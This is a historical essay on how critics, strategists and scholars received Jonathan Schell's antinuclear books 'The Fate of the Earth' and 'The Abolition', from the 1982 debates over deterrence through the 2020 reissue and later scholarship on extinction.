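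Finally, Draper called Schell's remedy "a disguised counsel of despair". Schell wanted people to "reinvent the world", starting with a phone call to a friend or a meeting in the community. Draper answered that if survival required so much, the chance of surviving was close to zero, and deterrence was "child's play" by comparison. He also asked how such a movement would reach the Soviet Union. Schell had written that because the Soviet government silenced its people, public opinion in the free countries would have to represent everyone and press all governments to act. Draper called this absurd, and it is hard to disagree. He was less fair in ignoring the modest interim measures Schell recommended, such as talks on preventing an accidental war. But Schell had not explained how those measures would lead to the end of national sovereignty, and he had no answer to this objection until he wrote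 another book.

### Minimum deterrence and the letters

Draper agreed that abolition was the only complete cure, but he saw no chance that anyone then alive would see it. He proposed minimum deterrence instead, arguing that once a country could devastate its enemy, any further weapons were redundant. Carter had said in 1979 that a single Poseidon submarine, with less than 2 percent of the American nuclear force, carried enough warheads to destroy every large and medium-sized Soviet city. Draper most liked that the policy let each country decide for itself how much was enough. He distrusted negotiations, in which each side gave up what it didn't want and kept what it did, so he had little hope for the freeze. He also dismissed a proposal by four former American officials for a pledge never to use nuclear weapons first.

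The journalist Thomas Powers, in another of the September letters to The New York Review of Books, argued that a minimum force could prevent little. A threat to destroy the Soviet Union might deter an all-out nuclear attack, but nobody would believe it as a response to a small nuclear attack or a conventional invasion of Western Europe, because the United States would be destroying itself as well. Powers wanted stronger conventional forces to deter a conventional war, and he thought neither superpower could reduce its arsenal to a minimum force without negotiating cuts with the other. Draper replied that Europeans dreaded a conventional war too, and that NATO's threat to use nuclear weapons first helped prevent both conventional and nuclear war.

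This reply leaves Draper open to Schell's argument. An American president deciding whether to use nuclear weapons against Soviet tanks in Germany would still have a country, and would put it at risk by firing first. A threat to do so is harder to believe than a threat of retaliation by leaders who have already lost everything. Schell aimed his argument mainly at the second strike, but it is stronger against a threat to start a nuclear war. He also raised such cases, asking what American leaders would really do if the Soviet Union invaded West Germany.

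Aron Bernstein of MIT and Jeanne Whitaker of Wheaton College conceded that Schell's book was "often hyperbolic and vague". They thought Draper had missed its main message, that nuclear weapons cannot achieve any of the aims for which countries have fought wars, but Draper accepted this and based his own case for deterrence on it. Their defense of a no-first-use pledge was stronger. The major powers had treated the Geneva Protocol of 1925 as a promise not to use poison gas first, though they went on stockpiling gas and training troops to use it. Bernstein and Whitaker said the promise held throughout the Second World War, but Japan used gas against Chinese forces, which could not reply in kind. The main powers fighting in Europe, which could all retaliate, generally did not use gas against one another. Draper answered that a country that promises never to use a weapon first gives up whatever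 advantage it had from threatening to do so, but he did not address the gas example. The restraint in Europe is encouraging, but fear of retaliation may explain it better than the promise does, and gas was much less likely than a nuclear weapon to rescue a country that was losing.

### The trouble with "we"

Jeff McMahan, in the London Review of Books, thought that Schell had misdescribed deterrence. Schell had found it contradictory to "threaten ourselves with something" in the hope of avoiding it. McMahan called this a caricature, because deterrence involves two actors. The United States threatens the Soviet Union, not itself, and there is no contradiction in making a threat it hopes never to carry out. McMahan also said it was "simply false" that a pointless second strike cannot deter, and noted that Schell had implicitly admitted that one could when he brought up revenge.

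That left Schell's moral objection that deterrence risks human extinction. McMahan thought it might have some force for people who already cared about future generations as much as Schell did. But he argued, using his example of a second planet, that Schell had not fully justified that concern, so the objection lacked a solid foundation.

Brian Martin also objected to Schell's statement that "we" plan our own extinction, but for a different reason. He thought that the people who run states and armies, and benefit from them, were mainly responsible. Because they acted from political and economic interests, he argued, a better understanding of nuclear war would not be enough to make them disarm. He wanted activists to organize from below. Communities could learn to resist invaders and repressive governments through strikes, boycotts and refusals to obey, and workers could plan how to convert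 arms factories to civilian production. This is more of a strategy than Schell had offered, but Martin had in mind struggles that might last "decades or centuries", and the missiles would remain deployed for much of that time.

Martin also corrected Schell's assumption that sovereign states were as old as recorded history, pointing out that nation-states and modern armies had developed together only a few hundred years ago. This correction helps the case against national sovereignty, because Draper had replied to Schell that such an old arrangement would be very hard to remove.

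Not all defense analysts dismissed the book. Peter deLeon (1982), in *Freeze*, reviewed five books on nuclear weapons while working at the RAND Corporation, a research institute known for its work on nuclear strategy. He called Schell's "probably the most pretentious" and flawed of the five, but also the most important. He found the usual discussions of nuclear doctrine "ethically sterile" and thought Schell forced readers to face the moral questions they left out. DeLeon did not say whether Schell had answered those questions correctly, but he credited him with following his argument wherever it led, including to the awkward fact that a disarmed country would always know how to build the bomb again.

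### The Abolition

In his next book, *The Abolition* (1984), Schell looked for a way to eliminate nuclear weapons without first founding a world government. The world, he now wrote, showed "virtually no interest" in such a government. He had not given up on the larger goal. A later appreciation of his work in The New Republic described the plan as a "way station" where humanity could regroup before taking on the problem of sovereignty.

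Under weaponless deterrence, countries would begin by accepting the political stalemate that nuclear weapons had already produced. Schell compared them to chess players who see how a game must end and stop without playing out the moves. The countries would separate their warheads from their missiles and then dismantle the weapons. They would keep their conventional forces and could build defenses against missiles. Inspectors would look for hidden bombs. Each country would also keep the ability to build nuclear weapons again, so if one broke the agreement, the others would rearm and could soon threaten it with retaliation again.

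The main benefit would be more time before a nuclear war could start. In 1984 the superpowers could start one within minutes, but countries that first had to rebuild their weapons would need weeks or months. In *The Abolition*, a review for the antinuclear paper The Peace Calendar, Roy McFarlane (1984) explained that the plan also gave military planners a fallback. If disarmament broke down, they could regain their old security in the time it took to rebuild.

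Schell had reversed one of his earlier arguments. In The Fate of the Earth, he had wanted to abolish conventional arms as well because he feared that a losing country would rebuild the bomb. Now he expected the possibility of rebuilding to keep the peace. McMahan had already doubted the earlier argument, since a country with strong enough conventional defenses might have no incentive to rearm with nuclear weapons even in wartime. The new plan also partly supplies the motive to retaliate that Schell had found missing from ordinary deterrence. A cheater with a few hidden bombs could not wipe out a large country, so the victim would still have people to protect and a reason to fight back.

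The book therefore answered Kirkus Reviews' complaint that Schell had no proposals for reaching disarmament. It also answered much of Draper's charge of despair, since abolition no longer required a new political order first. But some of Schell's friends thought he had given up too much. McFarlane was disappointed that he still relied on deterrence. He pointed out that Schell had quoted Einstein's remark that the atom had changed everything except our way of thinking, and had then started from that way of thinking. He also doubted that fear of disgrace would stop a superpower from cheating, though Schell was also counting on the threat of rearmament.

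Schell had not softened his moral position. The political scientist Scott Sagan recalls in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence* that the American Catholic bishops, in their pastoral letter of the period, gave nuclear deterrence a "strictly conditional acceptance" as a step toward disarmament. Schell refused to support even a conditional threat to use nuclear weapons. Yet a government that plans to rebuild its bombs if another country cheats is making much the same kind of conditional threat, though it would take longer to carry out.

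Solly Zuckerman, a former chief scientific adviser to the British Ministry of Defence, knew far more than Schell about how governments negotiate. Reviewing The Abolition for The New York Review of Books in June 1984, he called it a "sad letdown". As he read it, Schell was telling the superpowers to agree to abolish nuclear weapons without telling them how to agree. Zuckerman thought it "frivolous nonsense" to present an agreement as the key, since presidents, prime ministers and the Soviet Politburo had been trying to reach one for thirty years. He also asked whose status quo Schell wanted to freeze, a fair question in 1984, when the status quo included Soviet control of Eastern Europe.

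Zuckerman had been in Moscow in 1963 for the talks that produced the partial nuclear test ban. By then, experts from three countries had spent five years on the technical questions, and their leaders had hoped to ban every test. But the Soviet Union refused to let inspectors visit the sites of suspicious tremors, and American scientists kept thinking of new ways the Russians could cheat. The negotiators dropped the contentious issues before they went to Moscow. Schell's inspectors would have had a harder job, because a hidden warhead, unlike an underground test, causes no tremor. The Abolition had no good answer to this, or to Draper's earlier question about how anyone would persuade the Soviet leaders.

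Zuckerman did not discuss the most original part of the plan, the threat of rebuilding. Thomas Schelling, one of the strategists Schell had criticized in 1982, took up the idea of a disarmed world a quarter of a century later, in an article quoted by First Things (2009). He imagined a dozen or so countries with "hair-trigger mobilization plans" for rebuilding their weapons and lists of targets in one another's nuclear facilities. In a crisis they would race to rearm, because the first to finish could attack or coerce the rest. "It would be a nervous world," he concluded. Alex Bollfrass (2009), in *Freezer Burn, Part II*, replied that Schelling was still thinking in Cold War terms and overrated what a country could do with a handful of bombs.

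If Bollfrass was right, a country would gain less by winning the race, but it might still be afraid to lose. Schell's plan would greatly reduce the risk of a war that starts by mistake in a few minutes, but it would add the risk that a crisis turns into a race lasting weeks. Strategists were still studying this trade-off in 2010, when Christopher Ford examined it in *Is “Weaponless Deterrence” Possible?* under the names "countervailing reconstitution" and "virtual nuclear arsenals".

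## The book's reputation after the Cold War

After the Soviet Union broke up in 1991, the war Schell had described no longer seemed likely. In remarks printed by Boston Review, he said that the Cold War had at least been an "instrument of education" about nuclear danger, and that this education ended with it. In The Nation's *Jonathan Schell, Historian of the Nuclear Conundrum* (2007), Tom Engelhardt, who edited one of Schell's later books, recalled the 1990s as a time when people preferred to pretend that the danger was over. The strategist Lawrence Freedman noted in *Nuclear Disarmament* (2009) that clichés about living under the shadow of the bomb had disappeared from fashionable writing. Protesters had moved on to globalization, Iraq and the climate.

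An anonymous writer for NYU's journalism site called the book an "outdated, alarmist prophesy". The page is undated, but its list of Schell's works ends in 2003 and omits his 2007 book. The writer granted that The Fate of the Earth might have served a purpose in its day and found its account of an explosion over Manhattan chilling, but said a war with Russia now seemed remote.

"Outdated" and "alarmist" are different charges. The end of the Cold War made a large nuclear war less likely, but it didn't change what was known about how such a war would affect crops or the ozone layer. The writer called the book alarmist on the grounds that Schell never seemed to care whether his account was true. This is unfair, because Schell had listed his own reasons for doubting that humanity would die out. But a panel convened by the university had named the book one of the century's 100 best works of journalism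 in 1999, according to a tribute in Truthout.

### The Gift of Time and the arms controllers

Schell himself agreed that the danger had fallen. His essay *The Gift of Time* filled an issue of The Nation in February 1998, and he later expanded it into a book of interviews with generals, scientists and politicians. He wrote that the immediate danger of a full-scale nuclear war had been "greatly reduced". In *A New Opportunity to Abolish Nuclear Weapons* (1999), an interview with Metta Spencer, he warned that peace activists would "look like idiots" if they seemed unaware that the Cold War was over.

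In 1982, fear had brought huge crowds into the streets, but abolition looked impossible because the Soviet Union would not let inspectors in. After the Cold War, abolition looked possible, but few people were afraid. Schell therefore asked people to act from hope instead, though he admitted it was "an unproven proposition" that hope could move them as terror had.

The extinction claim also mattered much less to his case. Schell now argued mainly that the United States could not persuade other countries to do without nuclear weapons while insisting on keeping its own. Some 35,000 warheads remained in the world, and the Clinton administration had just confirmed that nuclear weapons would be central to American security for "the indefinite future". Schell wrote that a dozen bombs on the dozen largest cities of the United States, Russia or China would kill tens of millions of people. A reader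 who had sided with Brian Martin on human extinction could accept all of this. Schell had also named India and Pakistan as rivals that might copy the superpowers' reliance on deterrence, and both countries tested nuclear weapons three months after the essay appeared.

Some of the book's best material came from people who had worked with nuclear weapons. Bruce Blair, a former launch officer at a missile silo in Montana, explained that a president might have three minutes to decide how to answer a Soviet attack. He wanted to disable missiles, if necessary by piling boulders on the silo lids, before addressing their number. The reviewer in The Independent's *Tuesday Book* liked this idea but called Schell's proposals as a whole "unconvincing".

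The trouble was enforcement. Schell argued that a country with a few hidden bombs would gain little from them, since the nuclear powers had lost wars to small countries that had no nuclear weapons. The reviewer thought this was Schell's best argument. But Schell also relied on citizens to report secret weapons programs, which might work in Sweden but would be terribly dangerous in Iraq. Inspectors would also need a government willing to fight for them, and the reviewer doubted that Americans would do so after their losses in Somalia. Schell's argument about lost wars doesn't solve this problem, because even if a cheater couldn't rule the world with ten bombs, ten might well be enough to deter an invasion.

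The historian John Lewis Gaddis compared the leftover nuclear arsenals to guns that Americans forget in closets and sock drawers in *Why the hawks started worrying and learned to hate the Bomb*, his review of the book for the London Review of Books. He thought Reagan, whose policies had alarmed Schell's first readers, and Gorbachev had made Schell's cause of abolition a mainstream idea at their 1986 Reykjavik summit, where they spent a few hours seriously discussing a world with no nuclear weapons.

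In May 2000 Stanford University Press reissued Schell's two books of the 1980s in one volume, *The Fate of the Earth and The Abolition*, with a new introduction by Schell. In its description, the publisher cited India and Pakistan and reported that many experts thought the nuclear situation "more dangerous than ever". In his interview with Spencer, Schell had rejected that view of Washington and Moscow but allowed that proliferation might make it true overall.

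That fall Schell attacked arms control itself in *Foreign Affairs*, comparing it to the appeasement of the 1930s. He thought it encouraged proliferation by accepting that some countries would keep nuclear weapons. The Arms Control Association's *The Folly of Disparaging Arms Control* (2000) called his article an "unrestrained polemic" without practical proposals and listed achievements he had left out. Members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most countries forgo nuclear weapons, had extended it indefinitely in 1995, and by 2000 it had 187 members. START I, a 1990s treaty, had cut deployed long-range warheads by almost half, and 160 countries had signed a ban on all nuclear tests. The association also thought it unrealistic to hope that a presidential candidate would campaign on abolition when voters cared so little about foreign policy.

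Schell and the association both wanted to eliminate nuclear weapons eventually, and the association acknowledged many of the setbacks Schell described, including the Senate's rejection of the test ban. But Schell wanted governments to commit to abolition first and then negotiate the steps, while the association expected each successful treaty to build confidence for the next. The record since then doesn't clearly favor either approach. The United States and Russia cut their deployed long-range warheads by about 80 percent from Cold War levels, as the association had hoped, but neither gave up the rest, and North Korea built a bomb in the meantime.

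### The 2007 appeal

In January 2007, four former officials who were hard to call naive published an article calling for the elimination of nuclear weapons. They were George Shultz and Henry Kissinger, both former secretaries of state; William Perry, a former secretary of defense; and Sam Nunn, a former chairman of the Senate Armed Services Committee. In *Four Cold Warriors' plea for a nuclear-free world*, the antinuclear campaigner David Krieger (2007) found the article amazing less for what it proposed than for who had signed it.

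Shultz, Perry and colleagues (2007) argued in *A World Free of Nuclear Weapons* that nuclear deterrence had been essential during the Cold War but was becoming "increasingly hazardous and decreasingly effective". More countries were acquiring the bomb without the safeguards that the superpowers had developed over decades, and it might be impossible to deter terrorists. The four men wanted longer warning times, large cuts in every arsenal, ratification of the test ban and an end to the production of bomb material.

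Much of this resembled The Gift of Time, in which Schell had predicted that a Republican might take up the cause. Kissinger had been one of Schell's teachers at Harvard, and the historian Martin Sherwin later said that Schell's thinking "underpinned" the article. But the article cites Eisenhower, Kennedy, Reagan, Gorbachev and Rajiv Gandhi without mentioning Schell, and he was not among the seventeen other people who endorsed it. Its warning of human extinction comes from a speech that Gandhi gave to the United Nations in 1988. Schell could still have influenced the article, since former officials may have preferred not to cite a journalist who had spent years attacking American policy, but Sherwin gave no evidence that he did. Schell himself wrote in 2009 that Shultz and his co-authors wanted the United States to follow Reagan.

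The appeal by the four former officials made abolition more respectable than it had been when Theodore Draper called Schell's ideas "millennial daydreaming", but it did not show that Draper had been wrong about the argument of The Fate of the Earth. Schell had said that deterrence was a logical mistake even between two superpowers. The officials thought it had worked between the superpowers, and they wanted abolition because the world had since changed.

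Freedman remarked that disarmament, once the demand of popular movements, had become a project for elites. He compared talk of abolition to "easy-listening elevator music", which nobody minds because nobody is paying attention. He could not imagine crowds protesting in the streets if governments stopped making progress. He also expected the danger to rise as arsenals shrank, because a first strike might disarm the enemy if each side had only a few warheads, whereas a small advantage means nothing when each has thousands.

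By 2009 Schell had a place in the experts' debate. Perkovich and Acton (2009) published their study of how countries might disarm safely together with replies from Freedman, Schell and other critics. In his chapter, *The Power of Abolition*, Schell praised their detailed work on inspection and enforcement. He also welcomed their attention to particular countries, such as their suggestion that India might want a permanent seat on the Security Council in return for disarming. But he objected that they kept turning obstacles into preconditions. They thought, for example, that governments could not even imagine abolition until North Korea had disarmed. Schell answered that a joint commitment by the great powers would make North Korea and Iran easier to deal with, because Russia and China would hardly let others build weapons they were giving up themselves. This is plausible, but it assumes an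 agreement among the great powers, which Draper and Solly Zuckerman had said Schell did not know how to get.

In Prague in April 2009, President Obama called for a world without nuclear weapons. In May he met George Shultz, William Perry, Henry Kissinger and Sam Nunn in the Oval Office. The next January, the four men published "How to Protect Our Nuclear Deterrent."

### The obituaries and the 2020 edition

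Schell died of cancer in March 2014, at 70. Obituary writers remembered *The Fate of the Earth* mainly for its effect on the public. In a New York Times obituary quoted by Global Governance Forum, Margalit Fox wrote that Schell was "widely credited with helping rally ordinary citizens" to disarmament. The Associated Press' *Jonathan Schell, anti-war activist, dead at 70* called the book a "galvanizing best seller" but said some reviewers had found it shrill and overstated.

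Bill McKibben, an environmental writer and Schell's friend and protégé, made the largest claim. He said that the work had played "an outsized role in catalyzing the nuclear-freeze movement", which had then helped greatly to make nuclear war unthinkable. "Catalyzing" is accurate, because the book sped up a movement already under way. Rebecca Solnit wrote less carefully in The Nation's *What Jonathan Schell Taught Us About the Power of Nonviolence* (2014) that Schell had helped to start the Freeze, but the movement was older than his articles.

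The second half of McKibben's claim is harder to support. Reagan and Gorbachev declared in 1985 that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", but McKibben would need to show that the Freeze led Reagan to say so. Schell pointed out in The Gift of Time that American guidance for nuclear war still referred to prevailing in one until late 1997, so the idea was still thinkable to at least some people.

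The Library of America, which publishes standard editions of American writers, reissued the book in 2020 in a volume with The Abolition and The Unconquerable World, Schell's 2003 study of nonviolence. Sherwin, who edited the volume, said in a Library of America interview about it, *Martin J. Sherwin*, that Schell had made it "crystal clear exactly how a nuclear war would eliminate the human species". Schell had said only that it might. Sherwin admired Schell, but he attributed to him the same certainty that critics had accused him of claiming.

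Alexander Zaitchik, reviewing the edition for The New Republic, wrote that Schell's two nuclear books were the only protest literature of the early 1980s to "have lasted". Comparable books by E. P. Thompson, a British historian and peace activist, had long been out of print. Zaitchik thought Schell's books had survived because they focus on the permanent fact that people know how to build the bomb, with little about particular missiles and politicians. He also thought the danger was growing again. The United States and Russia had abandoned a treaty on medium-range missiles, and that January the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists had set its Doomsday Clock closer to midnight than ever.

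Zaitchik still criticized the books' politics. He argued that Schell had avoided the economics of the arms race and paid too little attention to domestic politics until The Unconquerable World, which covered how movements work only superficially. Schell had also not explained how Reagan's buildup rested on an inflated estimate of Soviet power, produced by people who wanted to end détente. Zaitchik attributed some of this to the pressures on a mainstream writer during the Cold War. But the omissions also help explain why the books lasted. The Fate of the Earth would have been a better guide to 1982 if it had said more about the intelligence disputes of the 1970s, but readers in 2020 would probably have found it harder to read.

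### Scholars return to the book

Specialists in international relations had paid the book little attention, which Van Munster and Sylvest tried to correct in *Nuclear weapons, extinction, and the Anthropocene* (2021). The Anthropocene is a name for the present age, in which human activity is changing the whole planet. Paul Crutzen, whose work on smoke had led to the theory of nuclear winter, popularized the term in 2000. Van Munster and Sylvest thought their field had overlooked Schell partly because he worked outside universities and research institutes, and partly because scholars had treated nuclear weapons as a military subject and the environment as a separate, later one.

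The few specialists who noticed Schell in the 1980s had mostly dismissed him. A Harvard study group answered his case for abolition by saying that "living with nuclear weapons is our only hope". The political scientist Joseph Nye called it "a verbal sleight-of-hand" to treat possible extinction as if it were certain. Van Munster and Sylvest reply that Schell was subtler. He accepted that deterrence had probably helped to restrain the superpowers, and in The Abolition he tried to combine it with disarmament. Their reply is a fair answer to the Harvard group, but it doesn't address Nye's objection to the precaution argument.

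Their case for reading him as an ecological thinker is stronger. In 1982 Schell was already describing the earth as a single system that people could wreck without understanding it. He called nuclear war the "cloud-covered Everest" of the ecological crisis and the more familiar kinds of environmental damage its foothills. In 2007 he wrote that people could ruin the planet without doing anything fanatical, just by living as they already did. He called this the extremism of the center and considered nuclear arsenals another example.

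In NRDC's *Jonathan Schell, Climate Change, and the (Still Pending) Fate of the Earth* (2014), an environmental advocate who had read the book around the time he started college credited Schell with helping him choose his career. In 2016, Bill McKibben gave the first annual lecture in Schell's memory and talked about carbon emissions.

Van Munster and Sylvest also traced where Schell's idea of extinction came from. In the early 1970s he asked the philosopher Hannah Arendt why she had written so little about nuclear war. "You do it!" she told him. "You have it in your bones." Arendt used the word "natality" for the idea that every birth brings someone into the world who can begin something new. Schell concluded that extinction is more than a very large number of deaths, because it would also end birth. Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of international relations, had made a similar argument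 in 1961, when he wrote that nuclear weapons changed the meaning of death itself. The German philosopher Günther Anders, once Arendt's husband, supported an accusation that Schell had plagiarized him, though he admitted he had been unable to finish Schell's book. A court cleared Schell of the accusation.

The idea of natality is one reply to Jeff McMahan, who had compared extinction to failing to settle a second planet. If what matters is that new people can still begin new things, the two cases are very different, because people would still be born without a second planet. But this reply makes Dennis Wrong's joke about Tristan da Cunha harder to dismiss, since a few hundred survivors on an island could continue to have children.

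Arendt's ideas also tied Schell to a human point of view. Van Munster and Sylvest quote a philosopher who found it "utterly puzzling" that Schell moved between treating extinction as a purely human affair and worrying about all of nature. They accept part of this criticism but call it partly anachronistic for a book written in 1982, when nuclear war overshadowed every other danger. Schell later wrote more about the extinction of other species, though he still believed that humans have a special responsibility because they can value the rest of nature. When he died, he was working on a book about climate change, which he had described to his German publisher as a "second Fate of the Earth".
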